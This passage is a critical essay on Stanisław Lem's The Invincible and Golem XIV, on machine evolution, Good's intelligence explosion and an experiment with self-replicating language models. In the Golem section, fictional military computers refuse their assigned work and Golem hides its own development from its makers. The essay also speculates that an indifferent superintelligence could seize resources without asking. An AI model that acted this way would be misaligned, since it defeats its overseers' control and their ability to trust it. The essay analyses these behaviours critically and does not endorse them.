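In *Fantastyka i futurologia* (1970), Lem condemned almost all science fiction for failing to think seriously about what might happen. A year later, in *The Futurological Congress*, he made fun of forecasters. The delegates have so many papers to get through that they only call out numbers, and the narrator, Tichy, has to look in the index to learn that 22 stands for a planetary catastrophe. He later finds himself in a happy future that turns out to be an illusion, maintained by drugs in a starving world of billions.

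Lem gave his own account of what was wrong with such thinking in 1974, when he described an "Archimedes effect", presumably named after Archimedes' wish for a fixed point from which to move the Earth. Weightless astronauts look free, he says, but they lose their bearings and wriggle like babies. In the same way, people whose thinking has no support clutch at whatever idea comes near. He thought books about humanity's inner ape, which would have caused outrage a century earlier, were popular because limits set by apes now seemed better than none.

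In 1978 he applied the same idea to autoevolution, answering a questionnaire on science and faith from the Catholic monthly *Znak*. He wrote that every religion, philosophy and legal code had taken the natural human being as its constant. None contained instructions for a "perfected" one, so anyone designing such a being would have no guidance. He thought there might be plenty of fanatics willing to try once the means existed, and called this probably the greatest danger ahead. Majewski remarks that the Lem of 1978 seems to be criticising the Lem of 1964. Lem's answer also came very close to Kołakowski's charge, which he set out to refute in "Thirty Years Later" (1991).

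He overstated the point a little. Stoics and Buddhists, for example, have described better human beings in great detail. But their advice concerns what people should do with the bodies and passions they were born with, and it is hard to say what a Stoic's courage when in pain could mean to the customer in the pavilion.

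## Machine evolution without makers: The Invincible

In *The Invincible*, which Lem published in the same year as *Summa*, machines change for millions of years with nobody to redesign them, unlike the people of Dichotica, who kept redesigning themselves until nobody could say why. Kukulak (2018), in *Cztery katastrofy i dwie ewolucje*, quotes a letter in which Lem says he is writing the novel "out of despair and duty", not for fun. He was more interested in his essays but doubted that anyone would publish them, and a conventional space adventure was sure to bring in money.

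### The dead crew and the black flies

The cruiser *Invincible* lands on the desert planet Regis III to look for a sister ship, the *Condor*. Its crew find the *Condor*'s men dead despite plentiful supplies, and tooth marks in the soap. Later one of the *Invincible*'s men is found in the mental state of a newborn baby. The ocean is full of life, but on land the crew find only clouds of tiny metal crystals, which they call flies, and the ruins of what look like iron cities.

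Dr Lauda, one of the ship's scientists, supposes that a ship from a planetary system in the constellation Lyra landed on Regis III millions of years ago. Its passengers died, but its robots survived and competed with the planet's animals and with one another. The land animals and most kinds of robot died out. The two lines that lasted longest were machines that stayed in one place and grew into the "cities", and flying machines that became smaller and smaller. According to Kukulak, the cities perished when the climate cooled, and the swarms survived.

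Kukulak notices that the flies' victory repeats an earlier pattern in the planet's history. Long before the robots arrived, a nearby star exploded, killing the great reptiles and sparing the smaller animals. He connects this with an argument Lem made much later in essays, that life needs a certain series of catastrophes to develop at all. On this reading, the flies won partly because of catastrophe, as well as anything they did better than their rivals.

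Jarzębski (2006), in *Modele ewolucji u Lema*, finds evolution everywhere in Lem's fiction, from the formation of planets to the history of knowledge. In *The Invincible*, evolution explains the deaths that the crew is investigating.

### What such a process needs

Taylor, Dorin and Korb (2015) point out in *Digital Genesis* that Darwin's argument applies to anything, living or not, that varies, reproduces at different rates and passes on its features. Scarcity matters too, because if every machine could find all the energy and metal it needed, even poor designs would go on multiplying. The novel supplies some of these conditions much better than others.

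| Condition | What the novel supplies |
|---|---|
| Copying | Lauda supposes that the robots could manufacture others like themselves; Lem does not explain how |
| Variation that later copies inherit | Lauda supposes this too, again without a mechanism |
| Scarcity | A sun cooler and redder than ours, limited metal, and rivals that need both |
| Selection | Lem works this out in detail, including the losers and why they lost |

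In *Stanisław Lem's Prescient Vision of Artificial Life*, the foreword to the 2020 edition, Hayles says that Lem meets the requirement only minimally because he was interested in the result. But copying is the hard part. The mathematician John von Neumann worked on it in the late 1940s. He first imagined a machine on a lake that built a copy of itself from metal parts floating past, and later moved the problem to a grid of cells at the suggestion of Stanisław Ulam, who like Lem came from Lwów.

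Von Neumann's answer was that the machine must carry a description of itself and use it twice, first following it to build a new machine and then copying it into that machine. An error in building affects only the new machine. An error in copying doesn't affect how the new machine is built, but all its descendants will be built differently and will carry the changed description. Selection can act only on copying errors, because building errors are not inherited.

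In *Summa*, Lem never explained what one machine passes on to the next. This mattered little there, because engineers keep drawings and remember earlier designs. The robots on Regis III have no engineers, so anything they pass on must be stored in the robots themselves. Unless the explorers had built in something like von Neumann's description, which is copied into each new machine, differences between the robots would have been no more heritable than dents and scratches.

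Lem also doesn't explain where new flies come from. If each fly copied itself, a fly that put all its energy into copying and none into defending the swarm would leave more descendants, and in time the swarm would consist of flies that did not defend it. Ants avoid this because the workers are close relatives and mostly leave breeding to the queen. The flies are nearly identical, as Hayles notes, so something similar may protect them, but Lem doesn't say.

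### Why the small machines win

Hayles attributes the shrinking to the robots' power source. They evolved to run on sunlight, and a smaller machine needs less energy. This explanation is incomplete, because a smaller machine also catches less light. Its advantage is that it catches more light relative to its weight. A machine a tenth the size in every dimension catches a hundredth of the light but weighs a thousandth as much, so it has ten times as much power per gram.

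Sunlight alone would still not be enough. Trees live on it and can grow to a hundred metres, because a tall plant shades its neighbours. The iron cities may have played the role of forests on the planet, but the flies could escape their shade by flying.

Because the units are small, the swarm also loses little when one is destroyed. Ten kilograms of metal would make one large robot or 100,000 flies weighing a tenth of a gram each. A single hit may destroy the whole robot, but destroying a thousand flies removes only one per cent of the swarm.

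A single fly can do almost nothing, and the swarm has no commander. Horn's essay on swarms in science fiction, *Das Leben ein Schwarm*, takes as its motto a question the Belgian writer Maurice Maeterlinck asked about termites: who rules here, and who gives the orders? Hayles cites computer simulations in which a whole school or flock turns together without a leader, because each fish or bird responds only to the four or five nearest to it, by rules that fit in a few lines of code.

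The flies' weapon makes intelligence a weakness. Together they produce an electromagnetic field strong enough to wipe the memory of a computer, an animal or a human being. A fly has almost no memory to erase, but an enemy that depends on what it has learned can lose everything at once, which is how the men of the *Condor* came to starve beside their food. The *Invincible*'s most powerful machine, an armoured vehicle called the Cyclops that fires antimatter, fights the swarm and is left with a disordered brain. It turns on the crew, who have to destroy it. Lem.pl's *The Invincible*, the estate's page on the novel, describes the flies as "microautomata destroying all intelligence".

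The magnetic weapon that erases memory is the least believable part of the story. Human memory is not stored magnetically, and hospital patients lie in very strong magnetic fields without losing their memories. A rapidly changing field can disturb the brain and even cause a seizure, but that does not make complete and lasting memory loss plausible. The clever robots should also have found a defence over millions of years. For example, memory stored as pits in a metal plate would survive any field that left the plate intact. Lem did give the planet's fish such an adaptation, a sense that warns them of magnetic fields.

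The outcome therefore depends on an environment that Lem chose to suit it, which makes the story a weak forecast. It is still a good objection to the belief that evolving machines *must* become more intelligent, since one coherent counterexample is enough to refute that belief.

In 1967 the American molecular biologist Sol Spiegelman and colleagues observed the same tendency in real molecules. They put the genetic material of a virus in a test tube with everything it needed to be copied, and at each round carried over whatever had been copied fastest. After 74 rounds the genetic material had lost 83 per cent of its length. It no longer had to infect anything, so the genes for infection only slowed its copying.

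Hayles concedes that on Earth the most intelligent species has tended to fare best, but Lem's account in *Summa* of the success of insects makes even that doubtful.

### Evolution without engineers

In *Summa*, technological evolution includes the people who make and use the machines. It differs from biological evolution because people can plan ahead and borrow ideas from one line of machines for another. *The Invincible* removes the people. The machines on Regis III are made of engineered materials but evolve by natural selection, so each change has to be immediately advantageous, as it does in animals.

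In "A Lampoon of Evolution", Lem blamed the faults of the human body both on protein and on a process that cannot plan. *The Invincible* separates these two complaints, because its flies are not made of protein and do very well without understanding anything.

*The Invincible* also suggests why people readily expect machines to grow cleverer. Since the Industrial Revolution, machines have become more capable because buyers paid for capability or generals demanded it. If that demand disappears, there is no reason for the trend to continue.

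Even with buyers, the trend is not guaranteed. Lem's "Weapon Systems of the Twenty-First Century", written in the 1980s, is presented as a summary of a history of future warfare. Nuclear weapons have made large, expensive targets useless, and armies have noticed that most military jobs require very little intelligence, so they replace soldiers and tanks with swarms of artificial insects. Here people choose the simple machines because simplicity has become an advantage in war.

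### From Butler to Dneprov

Writers had been discussing machine evolution for about a hundred years when Lem took it up. In 1863 Samuel Butler, a young Englishman working in New Zealand who had recently read Darwin, sent the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* a letter headed "Darwin among the Machines". *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) starts its history with him. Butler observed that machines were changing much faster than animals or plants ever had, and concluded that we "are ourselves creating our own successors". He expected people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, but thought they might be comfortable, since the machines would still need someone to feed and repair them.

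Two years later Butler changed his mind and described machines as extra limbs that improve the human race. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872) they are closer to parasites, which live on human greed and may leave the body to waste away. He also answered the objection that no machine gives birth to a machine of its own kind. He argued that plants that rely on bees do not reproduce unaided either, and that a complicated machine, whose parts many other machines have made, is more like a city.

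In all these versions people breed the machines, so Butler's account is closer to Lem's technological evolution than to Regis III. The Cambridge economist Alfred Marshall came closer to Regis III in about 1867, in a talk to a small debating society. He imagined a robot with a brain of wheels and bands that could learn, and supposed that it might make others slightly different from itself. Those best suited to their surroundings would find fuel most easily and last longest. He noted that natural selection involves "only purely mechanical agencies". The paper first appeared in print in 1994.

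Other parts of Lem's plot have precedents. In 1929 the British scientist J. D. Bernal described artificial worlds in space that would reproduce and compete for sunlight and raw material. In "Robots Return" (1938), a story by the American writer Robert Moore Williams, robots have survived a space voyage that killed their human makers and have settled on a distant planet, where they reproduced and evolved. They travel to Earth to find out where they came from. In Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety" (1953), an army leaves its killer robots to manufacture themselves, and the robots begin to design new kinds that look human.

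Taylor and Dorin found that most of these writers thought machines would inevitably become more intelligent. Williams's robots are curious about their origins, and Dick's can pass for people. Lem's machines also have dead makers and compete for sunlight, but his flies are not intelligent and will never look for whoever built the first of them.

Dick's robots point to something Lem left out. A machine that could design its own offspring would have the foresight that evolution on Regis III lacks. It could accept a bad generation for the sake of a better one, and intelligence would then help it reproduce. Lem's robots started out intelligent, so his story requires that their intelligence was useless for designing offspring, but he does not explain why it was.

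Taylor and Dorin searched mostly in English and missed a Soviet story that is closer to Lem than any of these. In Anatoly Dneprov's "Crabs on the Island" (1958), an inventor releases a crab-like machine that builds copies of itself from metal, hoping that natural selection will produce a perfect weapon. The copies vary slightly, and when the metal runs short, the crabs take one another apart for it. The larger crabs win, and the last of them kills the inventor for his metal teeth. Lem knew Dneprov's work and discussed another of his stories in *Summa*. "Crabs on the Island" already has copying, variation, scarcity and selection, and in it, as in Lem, evolution can produce something stupid. Lem replaced the one big machine with many small ones and the island with a whole planet, where no inventor is left.

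### Language models that shrink

Programs have been evolving in computers since the 1950s. At Princeton, between 1953 and 1956, Nils Aall Barricelli applied simple rules to rows of numbers and saw some groups of numbers copy themselves and others live on them as parasites. Taylor and colleagues say that many such systems produce a burst of novelty at first, then stop producing anything new in kind. This pattern is closer to the machine evolution on Regis III than to the evolution described in Butler's letter.

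A recent experiment comes closer to testing Lem's idea. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) had very small language models reproduce by von Neumann's method. Each model carries a text of a few thousand characters. When run as a program, the text builds a new network and trains it to output the same text, with occasional mistakes that act as mutations. The AI system Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the first texts, so these replicators had a maker, but after that they copied themselves.

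In one trial a hundred of them competed for a fixed amount of computing. The proportion of perfect copies rose from 5.5 per cent to 92 per cent in sixteen generations, so selection was working. In another, Hintze followed a single line and at each step kept the offspring that copied itself most accurately and with the least computing. The computing needed for a copy fell more than 20,000-fold. The line also lost its attention layer, the component that lets a language model relate one part of a text to another. It could do without this layer because reciting a single text requires only a table of which character belongs in which place.

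This is what happened to the robots of Regis III, on a very small scale. But Hintze had chosen to favor models that used fewer resources, just as Lem had chosen to make sunlight scarce, and the models' abilities depended on what he selected for. When he selected a different line of models for its score in a simple game of catching falling blocks, which requires memory, it reached a perfect score in 107 steps and used its memory to do so.

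Two of his set-ups failed. In an early version, he chose parents only by how quickly they copied. A mutant that barely trained its network took 99 of the 100 places, but its offspring could not reproduce, so the population was extinct a generation later. This could not happen on Regis III, where speed counts only if the copies work. In a second set-up, where offspring inherited the network's own numbers, twelve populations switched off the line of code that introduced mutations. They then copied themselves perfectly and stopped evolving. A swarm of practically identical flies might have reached the same point.

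Hintze does not expect large models to do the same. A model that copies its own file makes an exact copy, so there is no variation for selection to act on. He also had a small but real language model teach a newly built one, and after about two days on a powerful chip, the new model had gained a third of the original's abilities.

### What is left for people

Captain Horpach lets his first officer, Rohan, decide whether to risk another man to learn what happened to four who are missing and almost certainly dead. Hayles sees this scene as a contest between two sets of values. The crew act as if each person were irreplaceable and trust that the others will come for them, whereas any fly can replace any other. But only the crew have values. The flies survive although nothing matters to them, so it would be odd to say that they think little of the individual.

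The crew discuss exterminating the swarms. According to lem.pl, machines, including those people make, are programmed to fight by reflex until they destroy themselves, and only reasoning beings can stop fighting. Rohan walks alone among the swarms and comes back convinced that "not everything everywhere is for us". Although intelligence had lost on Regis III, it lets the crew see that they have nothing to win there.

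During the same years Lem was writing comic tales in which machines have taken over the universe and are as clever as people. *Fables for Robots* (1964) and *The Cyberiad* (1965) feature robot kings, knights and swindlers, and the inventors Trurl and Klapaucius, who build whatever a customer will pay for. Humans survive mainly as legend. The robots call them palefaces and consider them soft, watery monsters. In one tale, a princess will marry only a paleface, so a robot prince disguises himself as one. When a real human is brought to court, the robots cannot at first tell which is genuine. The tales satirize human vanity and deal little with how selection would shape machines, since their machines are never left to chance.

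## Golem XIV: a machine's argument about humanity's choice

In *The Invincible*, nothing on the planet Regis III rewarded intelligence, and the clever machines died out. In *Golem XIV*, the American military breeds computers mainly for intelligence, and they become philosophers. One of them, Golem XIV, refuses to plan wars and lectures to scientists instead. It tells them what flaws evolution left in them and what they will have to give up if they want to understand more. Its name comes from the Jewish legend of a clay servant that escapes its maker's control.

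In *Imaginary Magnitude*, Lem presents the lectures as a scholarly book published in 2047. The scientist Irving Creve writes an admiring foreword, dated 2027, and a retired general, Thomas Fuller, writes a resentful introduction on behalf of the Pentagon. In the story, engineers finish Golem in the mid-2020s, though Wojewoda (2025) takes 2047 to be Lem's prediction for the arrival of an intelligent machine.

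Lem wrote the work in two stages. The first lecture came out in 1973 in the collection *Wielkość urojona* ("Imaginary Magnitude"), according to Telltale Books' catalogue entry *Golem's Inaugural Lecture*. Creve's foreword, Fuller's introduction and a leaflet of instructions for visitors date from the same year. Telltale Books' *Lecture XLIII* dates the second lecture to August 1981, when Lem published the work as a separate book with an afterword. Golem tells people in the first lecture that they face a terrible choice, but does not explain until the second why they cannot avoid it by improving themselves a little at a time.

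### Breeding a strategist

Creve's history begins with the arms race. After a freeze on hydrogen bombs, the superpowers competed in strategic thinking, and in 1986 Washington set up a board to build a machine that would do it better than any general. Progress was slow while engineers designed each computer themselves. Just after 2000 they began letting programs evolve on the federal computer network at night, when it was least busy, and got sixty-five generations in barely a decade. Fuller explains that a lesser intellect could not assemble a greater one piece by piece, so the builders made an embryo that would develop by its own efforts. He compares this to uranium, which needs a critical mass to sustain a chain reaction.

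The builders also wanted loyalty, so they built obedience to the President and the national interest into the machines' structure, as nature builds the sexual urge into people, who cannot abolish it by an act of will. They chose this over teaching the machines ethics because a person can argue himself out of a moral code. The government ridiculed a Professor Patch, who warned that a sufficiently intelligent computer might cross an "axiological threshold" (axiology is the theory of values) and question every principle its makers had given it. He said that if it could not disobey openly, it would do so in a roundabout way.

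In 2023 Golem XII refused to work with a general after measuring the general's intelligence. Its replacement, Golem XIV, said it had no interest in the Pentagon's doctrine or in America's position in the world, and threats to dismantle it made no difference. Its successor, Honest Annie, whose name is short for "annihilator", accepted nine months of instruction and then stopped answering. Another machine told Congress that the best guarantee of peace was universal disarmament, and a general tried to assault it. The programme had cost 276 billion dollars. The Pentagon permanently lent Golem and Annie to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

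An expert witness in the story says that the highest intelligence cannot be the humblest slave. This does not follow from Patch's warning, because people can question an attachment, such as the one to their children, and still keep it. Lem even includes a computer "of unimpeachable morals" that passes every loyalty test in 2019. The later machines may have rebelled because they were cleverer, or because the board kept breeding for intelligence and tested their loyalty only afterwards.

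### The three laws

The first lecture, "About Man Threefold", looks at human beings from three viewpoints, starting with their own. An animal inherits instructions for nearly everything it has to do. Human ancestors lost most of these, and intelligence replaced them as an emergency measure. Intelligence left them with far more freedom than they could manage, so they limited it with customs, gods and laws. Golem says these worked only because people did not know they had invented them. Once anthropologists had compared hundreds of cultures, each looked optional and lost its authority. On Golem's account, anyone who reads enough anthropology is already in a position similar to that of the people of Dichotica, who lost their standards by changing their bodies.

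The second viewpoint is an engineer's. Golem sums it up in three laws of evolution, which lem.pl also prints:

1. **"The meaning of the transmitter is the transmission."** The genetic code lasts and bodies do not. A body is a suit of armour that the code grows, uses to reach the next generation and discards. Selection checks only whether a body passes the code on, and a whale or a moth will do equally well.
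2. **"Species originate from a mistaken mistake."** If the first organisms had copied their code perfectly, they would have remained the only living things until the sun went cold. But copying at the scale of molecules cannot be infallible, so errors built up and became species.
3. **"The construction is less perfect than what constructs."** Evolution did its best work at the start and has been getting worse ever since.

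Golem admits that the first two laws restate the biology of the 1970s in a provocative way, but the third is original. Golem says that people admire an eagle more than an alga because they confuse being complicated with being well made. The alga turns sunlight directly into its own substance, while the eagle eats mice that eat plants. The chemical processes in the eagle's cells run with a precision no human engineer can match, yet the body they produce works by levers, bellows and pumps.

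Golem explains the decline by the size of bodies. The earliest organisms were so small that a single large molecule served as an organ, and if it was faulty, the organism died. They also had to capture sunlight, since there was nothing else to live on. Larger bodies can survive poorer work by the code, because a clumsy heart is good enough if it lasts until its owner has bred. Borkowski, in *Sztuczna inteligencja a problem języka i tekstu*, states as a rule that the code's works become more complex and therefore less perfect. For Golem, though, complexity mainly accompanies the decline, which happens because selection no longer acts on the details.

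"A Lampoon of Evolution" had already found fault with the human throat, pelvis and heart. Golem goes further and claims that the faults have a direction.

### The alga and the eagle

Golem says it judges evolution only against evolution's best achievement, photosynthesis. But photosynthesis is much more uneven than the lecture suggests, with plenty of bungling at the molecular level too. The first step is superb, since nearly every absorbed photon sets an electron moving. But the enzyme that then builds carbon dioxide into sugar is slow, and roughly one time in four it picks up oxygen by mistake, which wastes energy. Most crops store only about one per cent of the sunlight that falls on them.

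Golem also says that if evolution had cared about progress, the eagle would fly on light. An eagle's spread wings cover a little over half a square metre and receive about 600 watts in full sun. Photosynthesis, the alga's method, could capture at most about 30 watts of that, while a bird of that size needs well over a hundred to flap its wings. Sunlight was enough for the flies of Regis III because they were tiny. An eagle has to eat something that has already collected energy from a large area, so hunting mice is a sensible solution to a different problem from the alga's.

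The lecture is more persuasive about why the faults exist than about its claim that they worsened as evolution went on. Selection does tolerate any design that works until breeding is over. But a standard of perfection that ignores what a body has to do will always favour the smallest organisms.

Golem says that intelligence came out of this decline. Large bodies were falling into disorder, and the code needed an overseer, the brain, to keep the tissues working together. Much later the brain developed language and began to pursue aims of its own. If evolution had been a better engineer, it would not have needed a brain, and nobody would exist to criticise it. Golem warns the philosophers in the audience against finding a moral in this, since "Bad technology is no moral evil", and says that nobody can find a non-arbitrary point at which technical facts turn into ethical ones. So the three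 laws cannot tell people what they ought to do about their bodies without other premises.

### The crossroads

These premises come from the third viewpoint, which involves Golem itself. Put in order, the argument runs like this:

1. A mind can think only what its organ of thought permits, and it cannot see its own limits from inside. Someone walking round the globe never reaches an edge, although the surface is finite.
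2. The human brain is already close to the limit of what its material and plan allow.
3. People will nevertheless learn to treat the genetic code as a general language for making things. They will grow machines from artificial seeds and go on to materials other than protein. Golem expects the attack on the code within a century.
4. Full command of this language requires more intelligence than a human brain can hold.

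Golem tells a fable about a signpost that reads, "Turn left and forfeit your head. Turn right and perish." On the left-hand road, people let a higher intelligence do the work. They receive its results but not its knowledge, and become like children who never grow up. On the right-hand road, they keep their reason by giving up their natural bodies and brains. Golem says they could also stay at the crossroads, but would stagnate there and feel like prisoners, because they would know what they were missing.

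Golem therefore describes three outcomes and regards two as defeats. It does not expect one dramatic decision, since traditions are already falling away and each step will seem fairly normal to the people who take it. Golem ends the lecture by predicting that "in casting off man, man will save himself".

Humanity's billions of people need not all make the same choice, though Golem presents it as either-or. Some could accept a machine's gifts while others rebuilt themselves and others refused both. The groups might not get on, and the refusers might have little power, so there would be a political problem of how different kinds of people can live together. Golem may overlook this problem because, as Creve remarks, it is interested in the species more than in individuals.

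The stagnation at the crossroads is also doubtful. A limited mind need not run out of things to do. The whole numbers alone have given mathematicians new problems for more than two thousand years. People can also know their limits without feeling trapped by them, as most people know they will never play the violin well and do not despair. Golem itself is a counterexample, since it says in the second lecture that it could climb higher, has chosen not to for now, and is satisfied with its present state.

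The warning about the left-hand road is the most plausible of the three. People who take a medicine already depend on knowledge they do not have, but other people have it and students can learn it. If nobody could learn it, nobody could correct a mistake, which was also the problem with the regulator and its advisory board. How bad this would be depends on how much of what the machine provided people could check without understanding how it was worked out.

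In 1973 Golem merely asserts that nobody can reach higher intelligence by modest steps that each keep most of what people value. Without this claim, the right-hand road looks much like the gradual programme Lem had described in *Summa*, in which no generation differs much from its parents. The third law doesn't support the claim, because a badly made body may still be possible to improve. Golem admits that it has spoken "categorically" because the proofs will not fit into human language.

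### Zones of silence

The second lecture gives a reason. Golem asks its listeners to imagine inflating a human brain like a balloon, so that its intelligence quotient rises to two hundred and then four hundred. From time to time the balloon enters a layer of cloud, which Golem calls a zone of silence. There the mind is paralysed, because it has grown too large to work in its old way and cannot yet work in the new one. If it comes out at the top, it differs from the original mind as much as people differ from lemurs.

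Natural evolution cannot cross such a zone, because a paralysed animal dies. Here Lem applies to minds his old objection about the heart and the wheel, that selection cannot make a change whose intermediate stages are useless. An engineer can sometimes avoid this problem by supporting the patient from outside. Golem did this by dividing itself into a part that did the rebuilding and a part that underwent it, with an alarm programme to revive it if the attempt failed. Afterwards it realised that the alarm would have been useless, since nothing can revive a mind that is already falling apart, and that it had had "more luck than sense".

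Better planning cannot remove the risk either. Golem says a mind can describe itself only with the means it has, and the next level always requires richer ones. It compares this to a club whose membership fee is always more than the candidate has on him. The zones also branch. Golem took the shorter of two ways through the first. Golem XIII, the model the factory rejected as schizophrenic, took the other, rose higher at once, then got stuck and disintegrated. A mind may also get through a zone and later find that its new form has no further way up. Golem compares this to insects, which evolved an external skeleton and have produced an enormous number of species without ever abandoning that body plan.

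Golem gives no odds, but if each crossing succeeded half the time, only about one mind in 4,000 would get through twelve zones and one in 260,000 through eighteen. Lem had expected autoevolution to replace the blind chance of natural selection with a plan. For minds above the human level it becomes a matter of chance again, though Golem notes that each individual decides whether to take the risk.

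To show that such barriers exist, Golem cites the logician Kurt Gödel, who proved in 1931 that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements about numbers unprovable. Gödel's result illustrates why a mind could not be certain that its next step was safe, because such a system cannot prove that its own rules are free of contradiction, let alone those of a stronger system. But it gives no reason to expect paralysis during the step, since a mathematician can strengthen the system at once by adding an unprovable truth as a new rule.

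The rest of the evidence is Golem's own assertion. Human brains may have stopped growing because they use a lot of energy and make birth dangerous, which are obstacles specific to our bodies. Golem concedes that the barriers differ in kind, that the human one is material, and that it does not know why they come in layers. If the barriers were not layered, people could enlarge their minds gradually, and the dilemma of the first lecture would be much weaker.

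### Good's intelligence explosion

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined such a machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it.

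General Fuller's chain reaction resembles this explosion, and both depend on what each stage passes on to the next. Good showed that a machine better than people at design could improve on their work, but not that the improvements would stay large. If each machine's gain were half its predecessor's, the endless series would add up to no more than twice the first gain. An explosion requires design ability to grow at least as fast as the difficulty of the next design. Golem denies that it does, since each advance always requires more than the candidate has. Golem describes long halts and gambles with many casualties, rather than the continuous rush upwards that Good expects.

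*Rozum wyzwolony* (Owczarek 2019) treats Golem as an example of the technological singularity, the point beyond which machines drive progress and people can no longer foresee it. The term fits the loss of foresight in Lem's book, which affects machines as much as people, but the usual picture of runaway speed fits less well, because Golem has paused its own development for six years to go on talking.

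Good's condition of docility distinguishes machines that tell us how to control them from machines that do not, but Golem fits neither description. It answers questions and has no malice, but it cannot make itself understood on the subjects that matter most to it, any more than one can play a symphony on a comb. A docile machine of this sort might fully explain how to control it in terms no human could follow. Good's paper opened by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, but in 1998 he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction".

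### Why Golem will not help

European philosophers ask Golem why it calls itself Nobody. It answers that it is an intelligence and not an intelligent person, just as water is not the Baltic Sea. It can put on a personality, and does so out of politeness, but a fixed character would tie up part of its powers with narrow concerns. It says "the more Intelligence in a mind, the less person in it", and that its kindness is good will with no one behind it. Creve, who is fond of Golem and knows it does not return the feeling, thinks curiosity is the only trait it shares with people.

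Golem quotes Saint Paul's words that someone without love is nothing, and says they describe Golem exactly. It does not want love, because it knows where love comes from. In its account, animals could not understand why they should eat or mate, so evolution controlled them through pleasure and pain, and love is one of these forms of control. But explaining a feeling's origin does not make it worthless. People who know why hunger evolved still enjoy dinner. Curiosity also evolved, so if a feeling's origin counted against it, the wish to understand more would be worthless too, and nobody would have a reason to take the right-hand road.

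Golem then imagines a child asking why it does not rescue mankind. It answers that if it made all atomic weapons harmless, people would go back to earlier ones. If it banned firearms as well, someone could still release artificial particles, which Golem calls telegenes, that people inhale and that replace a single gene in their reproductive cells. Nobody would fall ill, but after three or four generations a country might have few boys, or failing intelligence, and would not know that it had lost a war. To prevent this, Golem would have to stop all genetic engineering, then the development of artificial blood, which an enemy might poison by remote control, and in the end all science. It concludes that "people can be saved by changing people, not the world".

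The second lecture thus reaches autoevolution by another route, but its argument sets the standard of success too high. Golem is right that making atomic weapons harmless would not bring eternal peace, but it would remove the quickest way of killing hundreds of millions of people. The end of the argument also has a gap, because people who wanted to kill could use the means of redesigning human beings too, as an enemy using telegenes would.

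Creve says that humanity is safe from such machines because Golem has no interest in power. Golem adds that people could smash it and it would not defend itself. Yet it concealed its development from its makers, and when Congress asked why, it replied that Daedalus had not told King Minos everything about feathers and wax. It also needs at least several dozen kilowatts of electricity, according to the leaflet reproduced in Lem.pl's *Instructions*, whereas a human brain uses about twenty watts. A mind of the twelfth zone would need an ocean to cool it, and one of the eighteenth would melt the continents. Golem mentions this only to explain why such minds must leave the Earth. But a being that cares only about understanding has a reason to use the ocean before it leaves and, being indifferent to people, no reason to ask them first. Golem's restraint seems to depend on how little it needs at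 its present size, and perhaps on its good will, which it says has no one behind it.

### What silence means

Honest Annie is the only being that impresses Golem, which calls her its cousin and places her one zone above itself. She draws no current because she can release nuclear energy by thinking in the right way. She has lately become terse even with Golem, which suspects that she is preparing to climb again. When she first fell silent, officials suspected her builders of sabotage. The factory had blamed Golem XIII's behaviour on a defect, but according to Golem, XIII had briefly risen higher than Golem itself. A mind that has outgrown its listeners looks to them the same as one that has broken down, so a programme like the Pentagon's could not tell its best results from its failures.

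The audience also loses interest. *To Hear the Other*, an essay on the book, points out that the lecture halls gradually empty while Golem realises that it cannot put inhuman thoughts into human words. In the 1981 afterword, Golem has stopped communicating, and no one knows why. The estate's summary, Lem.pl's *Golem XIV*, calls this an inexplicable departure. Golem had announced that it would leave, but not when or how, and had said that nobody can know beforehand whether a zone is a tunnel or a trap.

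Golem uses the same idea to explain why astronomers have found no other civilisations. *Summa* had suggested that they shut themselves inside artificial worlds. Golem thinks that growing minds move out to their stars for energy, first as a ring around the star and eventually as something made of the star's own substance. The further they advance, the harder they are to distinguish from nature, because rigid machinery becomes useless at that scale. Some may occupy whole nebulae and think too slowly for anyone to notice. In the end they may leave the physical universe, though Golem does not know where they would go. It also observes that an abandoned ring would look like the cloud from which the solar system formed, but does not conclude that the solar system began as one.

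This explains why we would not see the most advanced minds, but not why we see no others. By Golem's own comparison with insects, the lines that get stuck should be the most numerous, and many of them should be stuck near our level, with radio transmitters. They could be missing only if intelligent life is very rare to begin with. Golem does say this in the second lecture, where it calls intelligence an exception among living planets, which are themselves exceptions. In the first lecture, it said that if life lasts long enough, some species is practically certain to become intelligent. Both can be true if few planets stay habitable long enough, but then the rarity of such planets explains most of the silence without the zones.

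### Lymphater's machine

Lem's first story about people making their own successor was "Lymphater's Formula" (1961). A mathematician, Ammon Lymphater, studies ants and wonders why evolution has made so little use of innate knowledge. He builds a being called It, which instantly knows everything within a range that keeps expanding. It tells him that humanity was never the crown of evolution, only a means of producing It, which evolution could not do directly. Lymphater destroys It, but It had known that he would and was not worried, because sooner or later someone else would build It.

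Golem agrees that evolution cannot directly make a mind like Golem's and must first produce a species that can design one. But it drops the idea that people were a means to this end. Nobody planned them, just as nobody planned Shakespeare when the English language began. Lymphater can only choose whether to become obsolete now or later, whereas Golem's listeners could become the higher intelligence themselves, if they accept that what remained would still be them in some sense that mattered.

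Lymphater's invention and Golem are equally calm about being destroyed. The invention expects to be rebuilt, and Golem says it has no wish to survive. The first reason matters more to anyone in Lymphater's position. If a dangerous invention is inevitable, destroying the first example only delays it, though the delay may be worth having for the people who live in the meantime. Lymphater has to decide this alone, whereas in *Golem XIV* Congress holds a two-year inquiry and a few congressmen close to the President decide to keep the machines.

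### How far Golem speaks for Lem

In 1972, while writing the book, Lem told his American translator Michael Kandel that through a computer he could "state things that I would not dare to say otherwise". In a later comment on Lem.pl, he says that Golem's views on the accidental creation of man are largely his own, expressed with more emphasis and pathos. He accepts that individuals serve the genetic code, but calls Golem's version of this idea somewhat exaggerated. He disagrees that human emotions are redundant, and says he never advocated that people should "abandon the human being".

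Lem adds that he published the idea of the selfish gene three years before Richard Dawkins, and his estate credits him with the theory. He did reach it independently of Dawkins's 1976 book, but the biologists W. D. Hamilton and George Williams had worked out its main points in the 1960s, and Dawkins built on them. The two versions also differ in substance. Dawkins was interested in competition between versions of a gene, which explains, for instance, why animals help their relatives. The first lecture treats the code as a single thing that all bodies serve, with hardly any mention of competition inside it.

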